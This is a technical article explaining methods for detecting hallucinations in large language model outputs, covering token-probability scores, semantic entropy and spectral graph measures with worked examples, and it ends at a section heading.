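# Graph-based and spectral methods for detecting errors in the output of large language models

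## What the detectors look for and the graph theory they use

Hallucination detection is the task of finding outputs of a large language model (LLM) that are false or unsupported by the text in the prompt. An LLM is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, and its wrong answers read much like its right ones. A detector gives each output a score, higher when an error is more likely, so that a person or another program can check the doubtful ones. One family of detectors builds a graph, which is a set of points with links between them, from several answers to one question or from signals inside the model. It then computes numbers that describe the graph. Many of these numbers are eigenvalues of a matrix, and the methods are called "spectral" because a matrix's full set of eigenvalues is its spectrum.

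### False statements and unsupported ones

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

That answer is wrong about the world. A different error occurs when the prompt contains a document and the output departs from it, as in a bad summary or translation. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) uses "factuality" for agreement with the world and "faithfulness" for agreement with the source, and an output can have either one without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If the user asks where the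 document says the Games took place and the model answers "Paris", the answer is true but contradicts the source. The usual term for a conflict with the prompt is intrinsic hallucination. Extrinsic hallucination is invention with no source to check it against, such as a description of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist.

Bang and colleagues define extrinsic hallucination more narrowly, as output inconsistent with the model's training data. Under this definition, a model whose data ends in September 2023 is out of date rather than hallucinating when it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. This distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Newer data would fix the Tokyo answer, whereas in the bookstore example the model should refuse to answer. But few people outside the developer can search the training data, and Bang and colleagues themselves use Wikipedia as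 a substitute, assuming that most advanced models trained on it.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would instead reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors. A wrong date preceded by an honest "I am not sure" would count as a hypothesis.

Most detection studies ignore both refinements and count any wrong answer as a hallucination. Examples are *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) and *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets, from trivia to computer code. This broad definition is practical, but *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the definition determines what a benchmark measures. A detector that does well on trivia questions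 may still miss a summary that departs from its source.

### Why fluent text gives no warning

A language model can write fluently and still state false facts. It learns spelling and grammar almost perfectly because their patterns recur constantly in the training text, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a person's birthday was too rare in the data for the model to retain, the model can still produce a date in the right format, and nothing in the format shows that it is a guess. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on errors. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong after the first stage of training. Later training could teach it to abstain more often, but most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than an abstention.

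Readers are bad at spotting the errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. When a right answer was paired at random with a wrong one, participants had rated the right one higher in about 59–60% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer in 75–78% of pairs. In a further experiment, longer explanations raised people's confidence but did not improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

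Those models are old, but a newer study with a reasoning model, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), suggests the same conclusion. It gave high-school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which the participants mostly could not solve themselves. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer judged it correctly 53.8% of the time. A one-sided explanation raised the share of answers people accepted from 57% to 66%. Each group had 25 people, so the differences between groups are uncertain, but no group's accuracy exceeded 60.4%.

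Detectors can exploit the gap that Steyvers and colleagues found, roughly 60% against 75–78%, because a model's computation contains information about its errors that is missing from its prose. Using this information requires some knowledge of how the model produces an answer.

### From tokens to attention maps

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, the software draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $A$ to a question $Q$ is the product of the probabilities along the way:

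$$P(A \mid Q) = \prod_{j} P(a_j \mid Q, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}).$$

How much the draw varies depends on a setting, the sampling temperature $T$. The model first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token $i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature $T=1$. At $T=0.5$ the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and at $T=2$ they become 0.67 and 0.33. When $T$ is close to zero, the model picks the more likely token nearly every time, so a method that compares sampled answers has almost no differences to measure.

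Between input and output the text passes through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a hidden state, a vector of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta) that encodes the token in its context. Each layer computes new hidden states from those of the layer below, and the parts that move information between tokens are the attention heads. For each token, a head computes a weight on that token itself and on each earlier one, then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The attention map is the table of these weights. For a text of three tokens it might be

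$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0.3 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.1 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In row 3, the third token gives half its attention to the first token, a tenth to the second, and the rest to itself. Every row sums to 1. Everything above the diagonal is zero because no token attends to later ones, so the first token always attends only to itself. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 such maps for a single text.

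### Three levels of access

Which of these methods a detector can use depends on who runs the model. Li and colleagues sort detectors by the access they need. Black-box detectors use only the text, which is all that many commercial services return. They can compare several answers or ask the model how confident it is. Gray-box detectors also use token probabilities. White-box detectors need hidden states or attention maps, which in practice requires a model whose weights the user can download and run.

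Services that expose token probabilities report them as natural logarithms. Google's developer guide *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains that a log probability of 0 means certainty, and anything less certain has a negative value. A token with probability 0.8 has a log probability of −0.22, and one with probability 0.2 has −1.61.

Gray-box access to closed models is inconsistent, and a method that works on one version of a model can fail on the next. In the Google developer forum post *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user reports getting log probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer describes requests that work on GPT 5.1 but fail on GPT 5.2. Another reports that the GPT-5.4 series returns the log probability of the chosen token but not those of the alternatives.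 These are users' reports, not company policy, and support may well change again.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a page in Chinese on calling its Claude models through OpenAI's software library, lists log probabilities as a field that the service ignores. Each request made through this library returns exactly one answer, so a detector that compares ten answers must send ten requests. Claude 4.7 and newer models also reject any temperature below 1, and the service lowers higher values to 1, so the detector's builder cannot adjust the temperature.

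### Graphs and the Laplacian

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Each edge can carry a weight, a non-negative number for the strength of the link. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) includes, as an illustration, the question of which city had Zeus as its patron god. A model gives three answers: "Olympia", a full sentence that also names Olympia, and "Corinth". Each answer is a node. An edge of weight 1 joins the first two because they agree, and the third has no edges.

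The adjacency matrix $W$ records the graph as a table, with the weight between node $i$ and node $j$ in row $i$, column $j$. The degree of a node is the sum of the weights in its row, and the degree matrix $D$ holds the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Laplacian is the difference $L = D - W$. For the three answers,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&0 \end{pmatrix},\quad D = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0 \end{pmatrix},\quad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1&-1&0\\-1&1&0\\0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

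A list $f$ assigns a number $f_i$ to each node $i$. Multiplying $f$ by $L$ gives, for each node, the weighted sum of the differences between its number and its neighbours' numbers. An eigenvalue of $L$ is a number $\lambda$ for which some non-zero list satisfies $Lf = \lambda f$, meaning that $L$ only rescales the list. $L$ sends $(1,1,0)$ to zero because the two connected nodes have the same number, and it sends $(0,0,1)$ to zero because the third node has no neighbours. It turns $(1,-1,0)$ into $(2,-2,0)$, which is twice the original list. The eigenvalues are therefore 0, 0 and 2. The two zeros match the two separate parts of the graph, which correspond to the two meanings among the answers.

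The match holds for every graph with symmetric, non-negative weights: the number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of separate parts (connected components). von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, proves it from the identity

$$f^{\top} L f = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2 .$$

If $Lf = 0$, the sum on the right is zero. None of its terms can be negative, so each term is zero, and $f$ takes the same value at both ends of every edge. So $f$ is constant on each connected part of the graph, but the constant can differ between parts. The number of independent solutions therefore equals the number of connected parts.

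Counting zero eigenvalues is unreliable, though, because similarity scores between real answers are rarely exactly 0, and even an edge with a tiny weight joins two parts of the graph into one. For example, "Corinth" and "Olympia" are both places in Greece, so a similarity measure might give them an edge of weight $w$. The eigenvalues then change as follows.

| Weight $w$ of the new edge | Eigenvalues of $L$ |
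|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 2 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.15, 2.05 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.63, 2.37 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 3 |

The second-smallest eigenvalue rises smoothly from zero as the link gets stronger, and it reaches 3 when the remaining pair is joined as well, so that all three answers agree fully. This eigenvalue is called the algebraic connectivity, or the Fiedler value, after the Czech mathematician Miroslav Fiedler, who published on it in 1973. It is zero exactly when the graph falls into separate parts, small when only a weak link holds two sizeable groups together, and larger when the graph cannot be split into such groups without cutting many links or strong ones. The Fiedler value alone cannot show how many loosely joined groups there are. Counting them requires the next eigenvalues too, since three such groups give three eigenvalues at or near zero.

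Raw eigenvalues need care when compared across graphs, because they depend on the edge weights and the number of nodes. Doubling every weight doubles every eigenvalue, and a graph of $n$ nodes with an edge of weight 1 between every pair has a Fiedler value of $n$. Normalised Laplacians, which rescale by the degrees, reduce this problem and are common for graphs of answers. von Luxburg warns that the literature has no single convention for the name "graph Laplacian", so two papers that both report its eigenvalues may have computed different things. For example, adding an edge from a node to itself leaves $D - W$ unchanged, because it adds the same amount to both matrices, but changes the normalised versions.

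### AUROC

An eigenvalue, or any other number, is useful as a detector's score if it tends to be higher for errors than for correct answers. Researchers test this on outputs already labeled right or wrong, usually by comparing them with a reference answer. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer.

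Suppose a detector gives two errors risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of one error and one correct answer. The error at 0.9 scores higher than all three correct answers, and the error at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. The percentages of pairs in the study by Steyvers and colleagues are the same measure, with confidence in place of risk.

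AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying all five by ten would leave it at 0.83. It therefore does not measure calibration, which is whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of error. Yona and colleagues show that a model can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell errors from correct answers, as when it gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. In the studies of factual questions that they reviewed, AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85.

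### Graphs over answers and graphs over tokens

Lin and colleagues sample several answers to one question and build a graph in which each answer is a node and the similarity of each pair is an edge weight. Ten answers give ten nodes and 45 pairs to score. The method is black-box because it uses only the model's text output, but it requires generating extra answers. Lin and colleagues average the two directions of each comparison, which makes the weights symmetric, so the theorem about zero eigenvalues applies directly to the graph.

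Binkowski and colleagues build graphs whose nodes are the tokens of the question and the answer. The attention map serves as the adjacency matrix, so each head in each layer gives a separate graph. The method needs only one answer, but it requires white-box access to the model. The edges are directed from each token back to earlier ones, so the weights are not symmetric. The theorem about zero eigenvalues therefore does not carry over, and the Laplacian of an attention map needs its own definition of degree.

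## Scores from token probabilities and from agreement among sampled answers

A graph-based detector has to outperform several simpler scores to justify the work of building the graph. Some of these scores use the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Others come from asking the model whether its answer is right, or from sampling several answers and checking whether they agree.

### Perplexity and length-normalised entropy

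Low token probabilities are a warning sign that a statement may be wrong. If a fact was common in the training text, a model usually puts most of its probability on one continuation. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of "Lionel Messi is a", after which "footballer" is very likely. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the one sampled will often be wrong.

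Perplexity combines the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ of an answer's $N$ tokens into one number:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p_j\Bigr).$$

Perplexity equals 1 when every token has probability 1, and it rises as the probabilities fall. Dividing by $N$ removes the penalty for length. Ten tokens of probability 0.9 have a joint probability of only 0.35, but their perplexity is 1.11, the same as for a single token of probability 0.9. However, averaging can hide one doubtful token, such as a wrong year, among many likely ones. Nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.1 give a perplexity of 1.27, which is lower than the 1.33 of ten tokens at 0.75. Manakul and colleagues therefore also tried using the score of the least likely token alone.

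Perplexity needs only one answer. Length-normalised entropy averages the same per-token quantity over $B$ sampled answers, where answer $b$ has $N_b$ tokens:

$$H = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{j=1}^{N_b}\log p_{b,j}.$$

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that this normalisation assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. The assumption can fail on trivia questions, where the reference answer is short and a long reply may be a sign of uncertainty.

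Both scores also mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is uncertain about the wording but not about the city.

### Asking the model whether it is right

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced a score called P(True). The prompt contains a question and a proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score is the probability that the model assigns to "(A)", so the method needs gray-box access. When the prompt contained no solved examples, the paper's 52-billion-parameter model was poorly calibrated and typically gave values near 50%. Adding five answers that the model had sampled for the same question to the prompt improved performance on short-answer tasks, but helped less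 on code and multi-step arithmetic problems.

An even simpler score is stated confidence, where the prompt asks for a percentage and the detector reads it from the output. This hardly works with small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters output near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong. The entropy of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better.

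Larger models vary in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

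A model's stated confidence can help rank problems by how likely it is to solve them, even when the problems are very hard. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. The model then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit, and its stated probabilities ranked the outcomes with an AUROC of 0.714. That is respectable given that the selection had already removed every problem on which the model reported low confidence.

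### SelfCheckGPT

Self-consistency began as a way to improve answers to reasoning problems by sampling several solutions from a model and keeping the most common final answer. A detector can instead use the share of samples that disagree with an answer as its error score. This assumes that a model will repeat a fact it has learned but give different answers when it is guessing.

Counting votes works for one-word answers but not for a biography with many claims. SelfCheckGPT scores longer text one sentence at a time. The model writes its main response at temperature 0 and then 20 more responses to the same prompt at temperature 1. An NLI (natural language inference) model, which judges whether one text entails or contradicts another, compares each sentence of the main response with each of the 20 samples. If $z_e$ and $z_c$ are the NLI model's raw scores for entailment and contradiction, the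 probability of contradiction is $e^{z_c}/(e^{z_e}+e^{z_c})$, and the sentence's score is the average of this probability over the samples. In another variant, an LLM replaces the NLI model and answers yes or no when asked whether the sample supports the sentence.

To test this, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators labeled all 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. The results are given as areas under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores the proportion of sentences that belong to the class being detected.

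| Score | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| Average negative log probability | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| Least likely token | 87.5 | 50.5 |
| Rarest word across the samples | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| Contradiction according to the NLI model | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| Yes or no from an LLM | 93.4 | 67.1 |

Every method's score looks high in the left column because chance is already at 73. The right column shows more clearly how much agreement adds to token probabilities. The LLM variant is only slightly better than the NLI one, and it needs 160 extra calls for a passage of eight sentences with 20 samples. Looking for the rarest word takes very little computation and does surprisingly well. A later detector, *SelfCheck-Eval*, refines that idea by pooling the counts of words with very similar meanings.

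Manakul and colleagues also tried replacing GPT-3's token probabilities with those that LLaMA-30B assigned to the same text. The average negative log probability then scored only 75.4 on false sentences, barely above chance. When a service doesn't provide token probabilities, sampling more answers may therefore work better than using probabilities from a different model.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures agreement among whole answers as an entropy over their meanings. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

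1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten at temperature 1.
2. Compare each new answer with one member of every existing group. The NLI model sees the question with both answers, because "Paris" on its own asserts nothing.
3. If each answer entails the other, put the new answer in that group. If it matches no group, start a new one.
4. Estimate the probability $P(c)$ of each group $c$ and compute

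$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c)\log P(c).$$

With gray-box access, $P(c)$ is the sum of the probabilities of the group's answers, rescaled so that the values for all groups add up to 1. The discrete version needs only text and sets $P(c)$ to the share of samples in the group.

Suppose someone asks a model which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, and it answers "Paris", "It was Paris", "The 1900 Games took place in Paris" and "Lyon". The second and third answers each entail the first and follow from it, so they join its group. "Lyon" starts a new group. The shares are 3/4 and 1/4, and the discrete semantic entropy is

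$$-\tfrac34\ln\tfrac34-\tfrac14\ln\tfrac14 \approx 0.22+0.35 \approx 0.56 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. An entropy over exact wordings would be $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, as if the model had named four cities. Four answers with one meaning would give 0. The score belongs to the question rather than to any one reply, so "Paris" and "Lyon" both get 0.56, although Paris is right.

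The two-way test is needed because one-way entailment would merge answers that differ in content. For example, "Paris, in May" entails "Paris", but not the reverse. But the test can be too strict. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked about the launch of BSkyB's digital television service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The NLI step put these in separate groups, which made a correct answer look uncertain. Such mistakes seem to be a minority. Kuhn and colleagues checked the grouping by hand on 300 answers and found it right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

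Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models (versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters) and five datasets of trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, search queries and arithmetic word problems. For each of 400 test questions per dataset, the model gave one answer at temperature 0.1, which they marked right or wrong, and ten at temperature 1 to compute the entropy. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. P(True) had 0.698, even though its prompt included up to 20 solved examples. The discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the full one, so it is useful when a service does not provide token probabilities.

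All of those models are now old, and P(True) was already improving with model size. Generating ten extra answers each time also takes more compute, so some researchers train probes (small classifiers on hidden states) to predict semantic entropy from a single pass. Published values may not be comparable, because the formula varies. Kuhn and colleagues' original version averages $-\log P(c)$ over the groups, weighting each group equally and without rescaling, so its values can exceed $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, the maximum of the discrete version with ten samples.

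### Estimating entropy from few samples

In ten samples, a meaning with probability 0.1 has a $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ chance of not appearing. The discrete formula assigns zero probability to meanings that do not appear, so its estimates are too low on average. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) corrects for this by estimating the missing mass, the total probability of the meanings absent from the sample.

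A meaning with probability $p$ is absent from $n$ samples with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the expected missing mass is the sum of $p(1-p)^n$ over all meanings. The true probabilities are unknown. SENECA takes the observed shares $\hat p_u$, shrinks them by a factor $1-m$, and spreads the remaining probability $m$ evenly over an estimated number $\nu$ of unseen meanings. It then looks for the $m$ that agrees with itself:

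$$m = (1-m)\sum_u \hat p_u\bigl(1-(1-m)\hat p_u\bigr)^n + m\Bigl(1-\frac{m}{\nu}\Bigr)^n .$$

With the shrunken shares $q_u=(1-m)\hat p_u$, the corrected entropy is

$$\hat H = -\sum_u \frac{q_u\log q_u}{1-(1-q_u)^n}.$$

The denominator is the chance that the sample contains meaning $u$, so the formula gives extra weight to meanings that the sample could easily have missed. In the Olympics example, with $n=4$ and one unseen city, $m$ is about 0.18, and the entropy rises from 0.56 to 0.84 nats.

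In simulations with ten samples from more than ten equally likely labels, the average error was 1.39 nats for the uncorrected estimate and 0.49 for SENECA. The benefit almost disappeared when McCabe and Huang used the scores to find wrong answers from five language models on six datasets. SENECA and four other corrected estimators beat ordinary semantic entropy, but the overall AUROCs of all five were within about 0.0006 of each other. One reason is that raising most of the scores changes their order, and hence the AUROC, very little. A variant called SENECA-U came third overall, behind a hybrid entropy and a continuous graph measure based on Laplacian eigenvalues.

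Better entropy estimates are more useful when the actual value of the entropy matters, for example when a fixed threshold has to work for both five and twenty samples. They cannot help if agreement among the sampled answers is misleading.

### When a model repeats the same error

If a model answers "Lyon" every time, its semantic entropy is zero, the same as for a model that always answers "Paris". Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to what they call confabulations, errors that change with the random seed.

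Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how detectors handle errors that a model repeats across sampled answers. They call an error self-consistent if 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 all mean the same as the model's wrong main answer. Across Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors.

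Tan and colleagues then built test sets in which the wrong answers were either all repeated errors or all inconsistent ones. The AUROC ranges below cover four models and two datasets.

| Detector | Repeated errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

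Semantic entropy fails almost by definition, because a repeated error gets the lowest possible entropy and so at best ties with a correct answer. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't fail by definition, yet they all got worse too. The probe held up best, but it needs white-box access and labeled training data. Tan and colleagues tested models from 2024 with up to 72 billion parameters, so their results don't establish how often today's largest models repeat their errors.

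### When a question has many right answers

Sampled answers can also differ when all of them are correct. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking for a composite integer between 1 and 100. There are 74 such numbers, and a model that gives a different one in each of ten samples is always right but gets the maximum semantic entropy for ten samples, 2.30 nats. Requests for a book recommendation or an example of a mammal have the same problem. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite MAQA, a dataset of questions with several valid answers, as evidence that uncertainty estimates can get worse on such questions. A builder can reduce the problem by rewording the question so that only one answer is right or by asking for the complete list, but open-ended requests often allow neither.

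### When the prompt contains retrieved text

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a document collection and adds what it finds to the prompt. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, 2025) proposed five axioms for how an uncertainty score should respond to the added document. They tested these axioms with two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral. The table gives Llama 2's average semantic entropy on PopQA, a set of factual questions, before and after adding a document. The first four rows use a keyword search, and the last uses documents chosen to be irrelevant.

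| Effect on the answer | Uncertainty should | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same, document supports it | fall | 3.78 → 3.21 |
| Stays the same, document contradicts it | rise | 4.16 → 3.55 |
| Changes from wrong to right | fall | 4.89 → 3.02 |
| Changes from right to wrong | rise | 4.15 → 3.55 |
| Stays the same, document is irrelevant | stay about the same | 3.90 → 4.32 |

The entropy falls in all four of the first cases, so it meets the two conditions that require a fall and violates the two that require a rise. The other scores tested, including three graph measures, behaved similarly. Even irrelevant documents lowered the average uncertainty over all PopQA questions, from 4.86 to 4.37 for Llama 2 and from 5.66 to 3.73 for Mistral. This is probably because all ten samples share the same prompt, so text in the prompt pulls them towards the same answer, whether or not that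 answer is right.

To correct this, Soudani and colleagues multiply the score by a factor that depends on whether the answer changed and on how well the document supports the old and new answers. In the best version, a fact-checking model called MiniCheck judges the support. The factor then ranges from 1.2 for an unsupported answer to 0.2 for a fully supported one, and 90% of the adjustment depends on how well the document supports the new answer. For semantic entropy with Llama 2, AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA.

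These are large gains, but most of the adjustment amounts to checking the answer against the document, which is a different method from measuring agreement. It also assumes that the retrieved text is correct, as Soudani and colleagues acknowledge. Some violations also remained. When a document turned a right answer into a wrong one, the adjusted entropy rose in only 41% to 67% of cases, depending on the dataset.

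### Consulting a second model

A better formula for the same samples is unlikely to solve these problems. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to predict errors from the table of entailment scores between a model's sampled answers. The network's AUROC estimates the highest AUROC that any method could achieve from that table. With three models and two datasets, the best existing method was already close to it. The same limit applies to graph measures computed from the table. A different network might do better, but the estimate suggests that large improvements need information that isn't in the table.

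A second model can help detect errors that the first model repeats across its samples. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. If one model always answers "Lyon" and another always answers "Paris", comparing the two reveals a conflict that neither model's own samples contain.

Xue and colleagues sampled ten answers each from a target model and a second model. They measured disagreement as 1 minus the average entailment score, first within the target model's answers and then between the two sets. They tested 20 pairs of models on three datasets. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, AUROC rose by about 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. A second model could help even when it was weaker than the target.

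The added computation depends on the sizes of the two models. Checking every answer from a 7-billion-parameter target model with a 70-billion-parameter second model adds ten times the original computation. To reduce it, Xue and colleagues accept an answer when the target model's samples agree strongly, flag it when they disagree strongly, and call the second model only for cases in between. Keeping 95% of the gain required calling the second model on 72% to 86.5% of questions, while keeping 70% required calling it on 40% to 49%. The agreement thresholds also have to be set on a labeled validation set, which had 400 questions in these experiments.

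Tan and colleagues' version passes the first model's answer to the second model and scores the answer with a probe on the second model's hidden states, so it needs no samples from the second model. Combining this probe with one on the first model raised AUROC on repeated errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93, but requires white-box access to both models.

The money-saving rule of Xue and colleagues can miss repeated errors because it accepts answers on which the target model's samples agree, without sending them to the second model. Setting the lower threshold to zero sends unanimous answers to the second model too, which could catch these errors but costs more.

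## Building a graph of the sampled answers and computing its spectrum

Semantic entropy sorts sampled answers into groups and uses only the share or probability of each group, so it treats any two answers in different groups as completely different. Graph methods start from the same samples, and often from the same NLI model, but keep a similarity score for each pair of answers.

### What hard groups leave out

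In the earlier Olympics example, three answers meant Paris and the fourth was "Lyon". Suppose the fourth answer is "France" instead. "Paris" entails "France", but "France" does not entail "Paris", so the two-way test puts "France" in a group of its own. The discrete semantic entropy is 0.56 nats, the same as for "Lyon", even though an occasional "France" indicates much less uncertainty about the city than an occasional "Lyon" does.

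Grouping also assumes that equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. When this fails, the entropy can depend on the order of the samples. For example, the NLI model might judge "about 1903" equivalent to both "about 1900" and "about 1906", but not judge those two equivalent to each other. The grouping procedure compares each new answer with one member of every existing group. If "about 1903" comes first, the other two both join it and the entropy is 0. If "about 1900" comes first, "about 1906" starts a second group and the entropy is 0.64.

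Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked one-way entailment on triples of sampled answers in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* and found that the NLI model's judgements were transitive in 97.0% of cases. So for short factual answers, the loss of degrees, as with "France", is probably a bigger problem than intransitive judgements.

### The eigenvalue sum

Lin and colleagues score the similarity of each pair of answers in one of three ways. Jaccard similarity divides the number of words that two answers share by the number of distinct words in the pair. It takes very little compute, but it ignores word order and can miss a "not". The other two use an NLI model's probability of entailment or 1 minus its probability of contradiction. Averaging the score over the two directions gives the edge weight $w_{ij}$, and every answer has similarity 1 to itself. The resulting graph is called a semantic graph.

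With $D$ as the degree matrix, the normalised Laplacian is

$$L = I - D^{-1/2}\,W\,D^{-1/2}.$$

Its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ lie between 0 and 2. As with $D-W$, the number of zeros equals the number of separate parts of the graph. Since real graphs rarely fall apart completely, Lin and colleagues replace the count with a sum that gives partial credit to small eigenvalues:

$$U_{\mathrm{EigV}} = \sum_{k} \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k).$$

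An eigenvalue of 0 adds 1 to the sum, an eigenvalue of 0.3 adds 0.7, and anything at or above 1 adds nothing.

In the "Lyon" case, the three Paris answers have similarity 1 to each other and 0 to "Lyon". The degrees, which include each answer's similarity to itself, are 3, 3, 3 and 1. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the sum of 1 − λ over the eigenvalues λ is 2, which matches the two meanings. If the fourth answer is "France" instead, the entailment probability between it and each Paris answer is about 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, so their similarity, the average of the two, is 0.5. The degrees are then 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 2.5, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.74, 1 and 1, and the sum falls to 1.26. Four answers that all mean Paris would give a sum of 1.

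Real samples give similar in-between values. Lin and colleagues show ten answers to a question about which rock group Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters were in. The answers had between two and three meanings, and the sum was slightly above 2. Answers to a question about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier were more varied, and the sum was almost 6.

The normalisation matters. With the plain Laplacian $D-W$, the eigenvalues in the "France" case are 0, 2, 3.5 and 3.5, so the same formula gives exactly 1, as if all four answers agreed.

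### The degree measure and eccentricity

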